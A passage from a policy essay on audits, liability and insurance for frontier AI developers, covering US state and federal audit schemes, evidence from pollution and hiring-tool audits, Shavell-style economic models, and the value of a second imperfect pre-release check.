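Following an adequate framework faithfully doesn't prove that a model is safe. Testers sample a tiny fraction of what users will ask, and somebody may find a new way past the safeguards the day after release. To judge safety, an auditor would have to run its own tests on the model and estimate the risk. The auditor would then be applying an outcome standard, with the same uncertainty that an Attorney General or a judge would face. The lawyers' complaint about duplication therefore applies most strongly to safety audits. A compliance audit produces information that an outcome standard does not, but that information is less relevant to the public's main question, which is whether the model is safe.

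### Schemes that go further, or less far

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have auditors judge adequacy as well as compliance. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems or developers. Each large developer would have to hire an IVO to verify that it followed its framework and to assess whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

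An IVO using that test could fail the developer that used the multiple-choice virology exam. It would also have better access than the Illinois act specifies, because developers would have to make their personnel available as well as their records, and it would return twice a year. It would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the US Attorney General. Violations of the draft's transparency rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, which would put much more pressure on a company than a single $1 million fine.

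The draft would also make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Without that immunity, few firms might take the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor. But an IVO that approved a reckless framework would have little to lose except its license and reputation. If CAISI noticed that an IVO lacked independence or used obsolete methods, it could revoke the license.

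The draft would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years, while leaving common-law remedies such as negligence suits in place. It has since led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on July 23. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, it would require ongoing IVO assessments only for "very large" developers, again to make sure that their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would provide for a decision about risk as well as an audit. Congress has passed neither version.

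California's SB 813, one of two bills Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) with expertise in assessing AI risk, but does not require any developer to hire one. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. IVOs may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on their conclusions. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. An early draft would have given certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

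The companion law regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only people on a state register may audit the internal controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for one as soon as their work on the audit ends.

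The California report is better than the Illinois one in one respect, because the auditor must list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in the access it received. This would warn a reader if the company had refused interviews. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to the state or the public.

A weakness of voluntary audits is that a company with a poor framework is the least likely to invite an expert to assess it. Supporters can answer that customers, insurers or later laws may come to require the audits, and that auditors will already be available to do them.

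The White House has so far relied on promises too, in the form of voluntary commitments that AI companies made in an accord signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they or the auditors know exactly what the controls have to achieve.

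| Scheme | Is the audit compulsory? | What the auditor judges | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the act and the company's framework | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not under these laws | Controls needed to comply with state law; IVOs also have expertise in assessing risk | The audited company |
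| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year | Compliance, and the adequacy of the framework | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes, regularly | The company's risk report, including its estimate of the risk | The public |

The last row comes from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California legislative analysis, the company proposed giving evaluators access to its most capable models and letting them publish a review of its risk report. The evaluators would say whether they disagreed with the company's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing that government should block the release of models that fail safety tests, as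 aviation regulators do with aircraft. Unlike the Illinois act, his proposal would make release depend on the findings.

Audits that address the same question can differ in how thoroughly the auditor investigates. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. At higher levels, the auditor has deeper access, relies less on the company's statements and looks more at the organization as a whole. At the top level, verification is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

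The Illinois act sets no such level. An auditor could satisfy it by reading documents for a few weeks or by interviewing staff and rerunning tests for months, and in either case might conclude that the company had substantially complied. The required description of methods would help an expert tell the two reports apart, but most other readers would see the same conclusion in both and might trust the weaker one too much.

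### The objection that auditors have no standards

Companies have resisted audit mandates mainly by arguing that AI has no real auditing profession. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the field "virtually non-existent". The committee's analysis quotes them as saying that the field lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work. After Illinois passed its law, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote in a *Chicago Tribune* column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the state had required an audit by a profession that does not exist.

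"Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades deciding how many invoices to sample and when to count the stock. Nobody has settled the equivalent questions for frontier AI, such as how many safety tests an auditor should repeat. Until they are settled, two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree, and a company could hire whichever one it expected to be more lenient. A court would also struggle to decide whether an auditor who missed something had been careless.

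California's legislative committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It thought the trade groups' letter showed that the main obstacle was missing rules, which lawmakers can supply, on who may audit, what standards they must use and how independent they must be. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, told CIO Dive that audits work best against defined expectations, and saw the two California laws as a first step towards requiring more audits. OpenAI said it preferred a federal requirement but that California could help write the rules for a national system.

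The history of financial auditing suggests that standards can follow a mandate. Congress effectively made audits compulsory for American public companies in the 1930s, before the profession had formal auditing standards. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not physically checked the stock, and accepted practice did not require them to. The next year, the profession issued its first formal statement on auditing procedure, telling auditors to observe inventories and confirm debts with the people who owed them. This history supports the committee's position, but the standards came only after a failure that hurt investors, and a similar failure in an AI audit could do much more harm.

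Writing the standards has proved difficult too. A June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to set both minimum standards and more demanding ones. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, and preferred the established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The federal draft would rely more on government. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards by rule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

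The lack of standards is a much stronger objection to adequacy audits than to compliance audits. Nobody can call a framework inadequate without some idea of what an adequate one contains. But when an auditor checks whether staff ran the tests they promised, the framework supplies the standard, and the auditor mainly needs access, technical skill and skepticism. The lack of standards is therefore a fair reason for Illinois to have started with compliance, but a weak reason for having no audit.

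### What audits and planning rules have achieved elsewhere

Statutory audits of frontier developers have no track record, so the evidence must come from other industries. The closest evidence on frameworks themselves is probably from factory pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied laws in 14 American states that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. The laws generally did not require the factories to carry out their plans. Bennear compared changes over time at about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Factories under these laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others, but the effect disappeared after about six years.

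This suggests that mandatory planning can produce more than paperwork, because people who have to look for a problem sometimes find one worth fixing. But factories could save money by wasting fewer toxic chemicals, while an AI developer that finds a danger may have to delay a profitable release. A developer also can't measure how much catastrophic risk it removed, whereas factories could count the pounds of chemicals they released each year, even if they reported the figures themselves. The fading effect is another reason for caution, since factories may have made the easy improvements first and gained little from later rounds of planning. Bennear's comparison also concerned planning, so it can't be used to estimate what an outside auditor would add.

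Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each sex and race or ethnicity by the rate for the group it selects most often. Employers must publish the results and notify applicants. The law sets no passing score, so under this law an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so the audit supplements an outcome standard, as in Illinois.

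For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required disclosures. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is evading the law. An employer that expected a bad result had good reason to decide it was exempt, because the published ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination.

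Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

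Illinois should avoid the worst of this because its act covers a few well-known companies, selected by revenue and computing power, and the Attorney General will notice if one of them publishes no report. But the disputes over access and qualifications could easily recur, and so could the lack of a passing score, since the Illinois audit has no minimum standard for the framework.

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where polluting factories have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other group, the researchers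 assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for chimney particulates. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was actually too high. Factories then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the terms of the job mattered more than the auditor's own honesty.

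Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that did so much damage in Gujarat. The ban on fees that depend on the findings helps, but auditors can still hope for repeat business. The effect may differ in size, though. A large professional firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution consultancy, and Illinois auditors must sign reports that the public can read. But "substantial compliance" gives an auditor much more room than an emission reading does to be generous without saying anything provably false. A reading is a number with a legal limit, and an engineer can catch a false one by measuring the same chimney again.

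The experiment also tested the reforms as a package, so its results don't show which one a legislature should copy first. Random assignment would be awkward for frontier AI because there are perhaps a dozen developers and few auditors who understand the work. Central payment looks easier, and Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Repeat checks may be easier still. A second team could rerun a sample of the safety tests that an auditor had accepted, using the same version of the model, and compare the results. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, so the state could probably fund these checks, but the act doesn't assign them to anyone.

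## When liability and prior regulation work better together

Audits and lawsuits each miss a good deal, but a legislature might still want both if one makes up for what the other lacks. Economists have studied that possibility since the early 1980s, mostly with chemical plants, dams and car crashes in mind, and have usually concluded that liability and prior regulation work better together than apart. In some cases they modeled, however, one of the two adds nothing. Liability would probably add nothing to regulation for an AI catastrophe that cost far more than the developer could pay.

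### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell argued that the four factors (knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative cost) favor liability for some activities and regulation for others. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gave the example of someone who chops down a backyard tree that hits a neighbor's garage. No agency could know how likely that tree was to hit the garage. The owner can probably pay for a garage, and the neighbor knows whom to sue. Liability also has lower administrative costs, because a permit system would have to deal with every tree, while courts deal only with the ones that hit something. Shavell (2012) added that courts can examine each case in more detail because they see only cases in which harm has occurred.

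Liability alone seems poorly suited to controlling the risks of asbestos. The harm can exceed everything a manufacturer owns. A cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes, so many victims never sue. Judging the danger takes medical and epidemiological expertise, which an agency may be better able to assemble.

AI catastrophes don't clearly favor either liability or regulation, because developers' knowledge favors liability while their limited assets favor regulation. Victims would know that a catastrophe had happened, but they might struggle to show which company's model had helped the attacker, especially if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. Administrative cost matters less than usual because a regulator would inspect perhaps a dozen companies.

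### A model of the two together

Shavell built the first three determinants into a model. A party spends x dollars on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Harm differs from party to party, and each party knows its own. The social goal is to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h. This total is lowest when the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, which is the Hand formula applied dollar by dollar. The ideal amount of care, x*(h), rises with the harm.

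Under liability alone, a party with assets y faces a lawsuit with probability q if it causes harm. It can't lose more than it owns, so it minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and its assets. This is society's formula with q · min(h, y) in place of h, so the party takes the care that would be right for a smaller accident. A party that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $70,000 and has a 65 percent chance of facing a lawsuit behaves as if the harm were $45,500.

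Under regulation alone, every party must meet the same standard, s, before it can operate. The regulator knows how harm varies across parties but can't tell how much harm a particular party would cause, so the best it can do is set s at the level of care that suits the average harm. Parties that pose less danger than average then take too much care, and those that pose more take too little.

When liability and regulation both apply, each party spends the larger of the regulatory standard, s, and the amount it would spend under liability alone. The more dangerous parties may exceed the standard because they have more to lose in court. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, since the standard needs to suit only the less dangerous parties who would otherwise fall short of it.

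In Shavell's numerical example, the harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. If a party spends x dollars on care, the accident probability is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra $10 cuts the risk by about 63 percent. The ideal spending for a party that could cause harm h is 10 ln(0.1h), which is about $69 for the least dangerous party and $92 for the most dangerous. The best single standard, based on the average harm of $55,000, is $86.12.

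Shavell worked out the best standard for three combinations of assets and chance of being sued. The average costs below follow from the same formulas and include both care and expected harm. If every party took ideal care, the average cost would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both together | Best standard when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
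| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

Using both liability and regulation works better in the first two rows. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, liability determines how much most parties spend, and the $70 standard matters only to parties that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 and 65 percent, the standard rises to $76 and matters to parties below about $31,000. In the last row, fear of lawsuits would lead even the most dangerous party to spend only about $80. The regulator keeps the standard at $86.12, so everyone just meets it and liability changes nobody's behavior.

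The wins are tiny, though. In the first row, adding the standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per party. In the second, joint use is 8 cents cheaper than the standard alone and 13 cents cheaper than liability alone. (Shavell's text ranks liability ahead of the standard in that row, but the formulas put it five cents behind.)

The model also leaves out the cost of running either system. Shavell suggested, for illustration, that each accident might cost $200 in legal expenses, which comes to 6 cents per party at the example's accident rate of about 3 in 10,000. Inspecting a party for compliance with the standard would surely cost more than 13 cents, unless the regulator inspected only a small random sample. Inspection costs would matter much less for a few very large AI companies. But in a model like this, joint use can be best without being much better than the right single check.

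### The layer that adds nothing

A potential AI catastrophe is a more extreme case of the last row of the table. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion in damages and its model could cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. Even if the victims were certain to sue, the developer would act as if the harm were a hundredth of its true size. With the accident curve in Shavell's example, it would accept a hundred times the ideal risk. Any competent safety standard would require more care than that, and the threat of lawsuits would not lead the developer to exceed the standard.

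In the model, the rule that applies before release provides the protection, so the legislature could abolish damages for catastrophes without making anyone less safe. This is the opposite of what the company lawyers who thought the audit was a waste had complained about. The result applies only to damages after the harm, because a ban on unreasonable risk that a regulator enforces at release is itself prior regulation.

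The result also depends on a process rule that sets a real minimum. In Shavell's model, the regulator chooses that minimum, s. Under the Illinois act, the developer writes its own safety framework, which is close to choosing its own s and then being checked for compliance. A developer that worried only about lawsuits would promise the care it already planned to take, so auditing that promise would add nothing in the model. Public criticism may push developers to promise more, but the model still gives better support to the federal draft, in which auditors would judge whether the framework was adequate, than to an audit confined to compliance.

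Liability still gives developers a reason to prevent harms they can pay for, which will probably include most of the harms people sue over. Some of the precautions those lawsuits encourage, such as watching for users planning cyberattacks, could also make a catastrophe less likely.

Shavell (1986) found in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $2 million precaution would halve a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company half a percent of its assets on average, so only a company with more than $400 million in assets will take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if an accident happens. It therefore saves a full 1 percent of its assets on average,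 so any company with more than $200 million will take the precaution.

Strict liability is worse than negligence at making a company with limited assets take care, which is a problem for people who want strict liability for AI because the stakes are so high. But it does more than negligence to limit how many risky models a company releases. Safety rules don't limit the number either, because a developer that meets them can release as many models as it likes.

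### When nobody knows what a court will require

Shavell's argument for combining liability with prior regulation relies on injurers who can't pay or may never be sued. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987 working paper; journal article 1990) gives a reason that applies even to a rich company whose victims are sure to sue. Under negligence, the company has to guess what level of care a court will later consider reasonable. That uncertainty pushes its spending in opposite directions.

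Suppose a developer's ideal spending on care is $40 million. At that level, $10 million of expected harm remains, and another $1 million of care would prevent about $1 million of harm. The developer thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anything from $20 million to $60 million, so if it spends $40 million, it has a 50 percent chance of being liable. Cutting that spending by $1 million would add about $1 million of expected harm, and the developer expects to pay for half of it, or $500,000. The cut also makes it 2.5 percentage points more likely to fall short of the court's standard, and 2.5 percent of $10 million is $250,000. The developer saves $1 million at an expected cost of $750,000, so it makes the cut.

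Suppose the developer can predict the court better and expects a standard between $35 million and $45 million. The same cut now adds 10 percentage points to its chance of liability, which costs it $1 million on top of the $500,000. The developer would then do better to spend more than the ideal amount, because a little extra care makes it much less likely to be held liable.

Companies therefore take too little care when they are very uncertain about the legal standard, and too much when they are slightly uncertain. Kolstad and colleagues also found that companies take too little care if they expect courts to be lenient enough, or if further precautions are very expensive once care is at the ideal level. They cited genetic engineering as a new technology with great uncertainty, and car accidents as a familiar risk with little. Frontier AI is surely closer to genetic engineering as it stood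 in 1987.

A minimum safety rule helps only when companies would otherwise take too little care. In the model, a company assumes that no court will accept less care than regulation requires, so the rule raises the lowest level of care the company thinks a court might accept. With a minimum of $30 million, the developer in the first example expects the court to require between $30 million and $60 million, and it spends exactly $40 million. If the regulator set the minimum at $40 million, the developer would spend too much, about $43 million. When companies already take too much care, a minimum high enough to change their expectations increases the excess. It may then be better to soften liability, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argued that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes replace liability entirely.

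In a comment under the same title, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out a mistake in the proof. Kolstad and colleagues had multiplied the chance of liability by the average expected harm, when they should have used the expected harm in cases where the court finds the company liable. The two can differ because evidence that an accident was worse than expected may lead a court both to demand more care and to award more money. Ewerhart and Schmitz repaired the proof by also assuming that damages equal the harm expected beforehand instead of the harm that happened, and that the accident probability doesn't depend on what the court later learns.

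Neither assumption is very realistic for an AI catastrophe, although the paper calls both mild. Courts normally base damages on the actual harm, and a disaster would probably change a court's view of how likely it had been. Without the assumptions, a company that could pay the damages would probably take more care than the original formula implies, so fewer companies would need a minimum rule to push them. It still seems right that uncertainty can lead companies to take too much or too little care.

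*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019) later reached a similar conclusion about harms that money can't fully compensate, such as death or serious injury. In these cases too, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the regulatory standard should be lower than the one courts apply. But the article is about victims who can limit their own exposure to the risk, and bystanders in an epidemic or a blackout usually have little chance to do so.

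In these models, how strict the minimum should be therefore depends on whether the developer could pay for the harm. If it could, the regulator should require less than the ideal level of care and leave the rest to liability, for example by making every developer run a short list of tests. For catastrophes, liability will not raise care above the minimum, so the regulator has to require the full amount itself. A legislature that copied the modest minimum from ordinary accident law into a law on catastrophic AI risk would require too little care.

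### What the models assume

In both models, officials can measure care, as they can with sprinklers or the thickness of a tanker's hull. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalents are hours of testing or dollars spent on safeguards, but a company can raise either one without making its AI safer. If a regulator required 1,000 hours of adversarial testing, a developer could spend some of them repeating attacks that it already knew its safeguards would stop.

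The models also assume that every party meets the standard. Shavell thought that imperfect enforcement wouldn't essentially change the analysis, while Kolstad and colleagues accepted that uncertainty about enforcement would complicate the case for joint use. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A developer that could save $40 million by skipping a safeguard promised in its framework would still profit even if the Attorney General were certain to find out, unless bad publicity or lawsuits made up the difference. A process rule with such low fines depends partly on liability to make developers comply, at least for harms small enough for the developer to pay for.

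A third assumption is that the regulator knows enough to choose a good standard. In Shavell's model, the regulator needs to know only the average harm and the effect of care, but experts on AI catastrophes could easily misjudge either by a factor of ten. If the regulator in the numerical example underestimated the average harm tenfold, it would set a standard of $63, and with no liability the average cost would rise from $96 to $163. If it overestimated the harm tenfold, it would set a standard of $109, and the cost would rise only to $110. Overestimating adds so little partly because the model leaves out parties that would give up the activity rather than meet the standard. An AI standard that was far too strict could keep useful models off the market.

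Liability would limit the damage from the first mistake. Even with assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of suit, nearly every party would spend more than $63 for fear of lawsuits, and the average cost would be about $99. Liability can therefore help a great deal when the standard is badly chosen, even if it adds nothing when the standard is well chosen. This is probably the best economic argument for keeping liability as a second layer, though it weakens as the possible harm grows relative to the developer's assets. When the harm is a hundred times what the developer can pay, lawsuits would correct only a very bad standard.

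Finally, Shavell's basic model assumes that each party knows how much harm it could do. In an extension, the party knows one part of the harm and only the regulator knows the other, which may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $81 if the hidden part is $20,000 and $70 if it is $10,000. If the hidden part is $0, the regulator should set no standard, because parties already worry more than they need to.

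Governments may know things about AI risk that developers don't, such as classified details about the steps at which most attempts to build a weapon fail. Developers may also be too optimistic. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) warns of a "winner's curse", in which the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks. Liability can't correct that optimism, because companies don't expect to pay for disasters they don't think they will cause.

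### Repairing liability instead

If the problem with liability is that companies don't expect to pay for the harm they cause, a legislature could fix that directly instead of adding a second check. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in how large a harm they could handle.

While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues argued in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) that liability should replace the Act's complicated advance duties for "high-risk" systems. They considered some of those duties impossible to meet, such as a draft requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", and expected companies to game the rules.

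Under this alternative, who is liable depends on where the problem comes from and how often the system changes. If a country redesigns its license plates, the developer of a plate-reading system must update it. If a driver gets into a parking garage with a fake plate, the garage operator bears the loss. If people manipulate the data of a continually updated chatbot, the developer and the business that deploys it share liability.

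Harms of this kind happen often, are fairly easy to trace and cost less than the company owns. Liability also suits them under Shavell's determinants, so the two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Kretschmer and colleagues accepted that society might want to prohibit some AI systems in advance, whose risks they compared to those of nuclear technology. Their proposal therefore still leaves a need for some prior check on the most dangerous models.

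Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has tried to make liability work for catastrophes as well. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagreed with commentators who saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identified two faults in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence. But as Weil explained in the magazine Noema, a company that has already caused enough harm to bankrupt itself has no financial reason to avoid causing more.

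In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that indicates a risk of catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that might have happened. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause.

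The proposal works only for catastrophes that are much less likely than their warning shots, meaning smaller accidents of the same kind. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $500 million. If it also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a warning shot, punitive damages of $10 billion after a warning shot would make the developer expect to pay $500 million, and a developer with $50 billion could afford them. But if the chance of a warning shot is 1 in 1,000, the damages have to be $500 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again.

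Weil acknowledged this limit in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, writing that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Weil also conceded there that courts couldn't sensibly make a leading developer pay for the harm that follows when its advances push rivals to hurry.

Companies might also learn to prevent the warning shots without reducing the larger danger. For example, a developer could train a model to stop making embarrassing small mistakes while leaving it just as able to help with a serious attack. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a real problem. The proposed remedy would base punitive damages heavily on how far precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court would need good evidence of that relationship and an estimate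 of the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Assessing these would be at least as hard as the judgment that critics doubt a regulator could make under an unreasonable-risk standard.

Another remedy is to require developers to buy insurance, since few would buy enough voluntarily. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone who owns $30,000 and might do $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium for full cover on losses that they would never have to pay. A legal requirement solves that problem, but Shavell found that its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. If it can, it charges careless customers more, and everyone takes ideal care. If it can't, fully insured companies take no care, because the insurer pays for any harm. In Shavell's example, a power company with assets of $200 million that must buy $1 billion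 of cover for a nuclear plant might spend less on training its operators if the insurer couldn't detect it.

Trout used the nuclear industry to argue that insurers can judge how safely a company operates. American nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants. A mutual insurer owned by the power companies requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. The institute once got a company's chief executive removed by showing the board and the federal regulator warnings that managers had ignored.

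Trout proposed strict liability for AI catastrophes, up to a cap well above what developers could pay themselves, along with compulsory insurance. Trout thought raising the cap far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. In the $5 trillion example, a $200 billion cap would still leave 96 percent of the harm uncovered, and Trout did not present the scheme as a full substitute for regulation.

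Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, acknowledges that insurers have sometimes regulated poorly, setting premiums too low to win customers or encouraging box-checking. It concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but that this is unlikely to happen through the market alone. Trout proposes a law that would make insurance mandatory only for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. The law would forbid a developer to rely on a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The argument is plausible for nuclear plants, where insurers have had decades to learn what a well-run plant looks like. Insurers of frontier models would lack that experience and, like auditors, would face a shortage of testing standards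 and qualified people.

Compulsory insurance therefore brings back the prior check that liability was supposed to make unnecessary, because someone has to examine the developer's precautions before any harm occurs. The main difference from an Illinois audit is that the examiner would lose money by being too generous. Weil now wants insurance as well. A February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. To apply such a requirement, someone would have to measure those capabilities before release and make sure the developer hadn't understated them to save on premiums.

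## How much a second imperfect check adds

An insurer, auditor or regulator who examines a model before release will sometimes approve a dangerous one, and a second examiner might catch it. If a regulator misses 20 percent of unsafe releases and an auditor misses 30 percent, the share that gets past both is 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3) only if either examiner can stop a release and their mistakes are unrelated.

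Liability can't be multiplied in this way, because a lawsuit doesn't stop a release. Fear of a lawsuit may lead a developer to propose fewer unsafe releases, but it doesn't change the share of those that get past the examiners. The Illinois audit doesn't qualify either, since a release doesn't have to wait for it. The European rules for driverless vehicles do qualify, because failing either the audit or the vehicle assessment blocks approval. Suppose a legislature set up a similar system for AI, in which a regulator blocks any model that poses an unreasonable risk and an auditor must also approve the developer's procedures before release.

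### The arithmetic of two checks

Write m1 for the regulator's miss rate and m2 for the auditor's. The share of unsafe releases that get past both is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the regulator's mistakes reveal nothing about the auditor's, and positive if the two tend to miss the same models. With miss rates of 0.2 and 0.3 and no correlation, the answer is 0.06. With a correlation of 0.4 it is 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.183, or about 0.133, so more than twice as many unsafe models get through.

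The auditor misses 30 percent of all unsafe releases, but the audit matters only for those the regulator has already missed. At a correlation of r = 0.4, the auditor misses 67 percent of these, and at about 0.76 the auditor misses all of them.

An extra check also stops more safe models. If the regulator stops 5 percent of safe models, the auditor stops 10 percent, and their errors are unrelated, together they stop 14.5 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.90).

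Whether the audit is worthwhile then depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose 2 percent of proposed releases are unsafe, and each one that gets through causes an expected loss of $10 billion (for example, a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe). A wrongful delay costs $100 million, and the audit itself costs $2 million. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

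With the regulator alone, the expected loss from missed models is 2% × 20% × $10 billion, or $40 million per proposed release. An audit whose misses were unrelated to the regulator's would cut that to $12 million, saving $28 million. But the auditor would also wrongly delay another 9.5% of safe releases, at an average cost of $9.3 million per proposed release, and charge $2 million. The net benefit would be $16.7 million. If the correlation between the two checks' misses (r) is 0.4, the saving falls to $13.3 million and the net benefit to $2 million. Above a correlation of about 0.46, the audit costs more than it saves.

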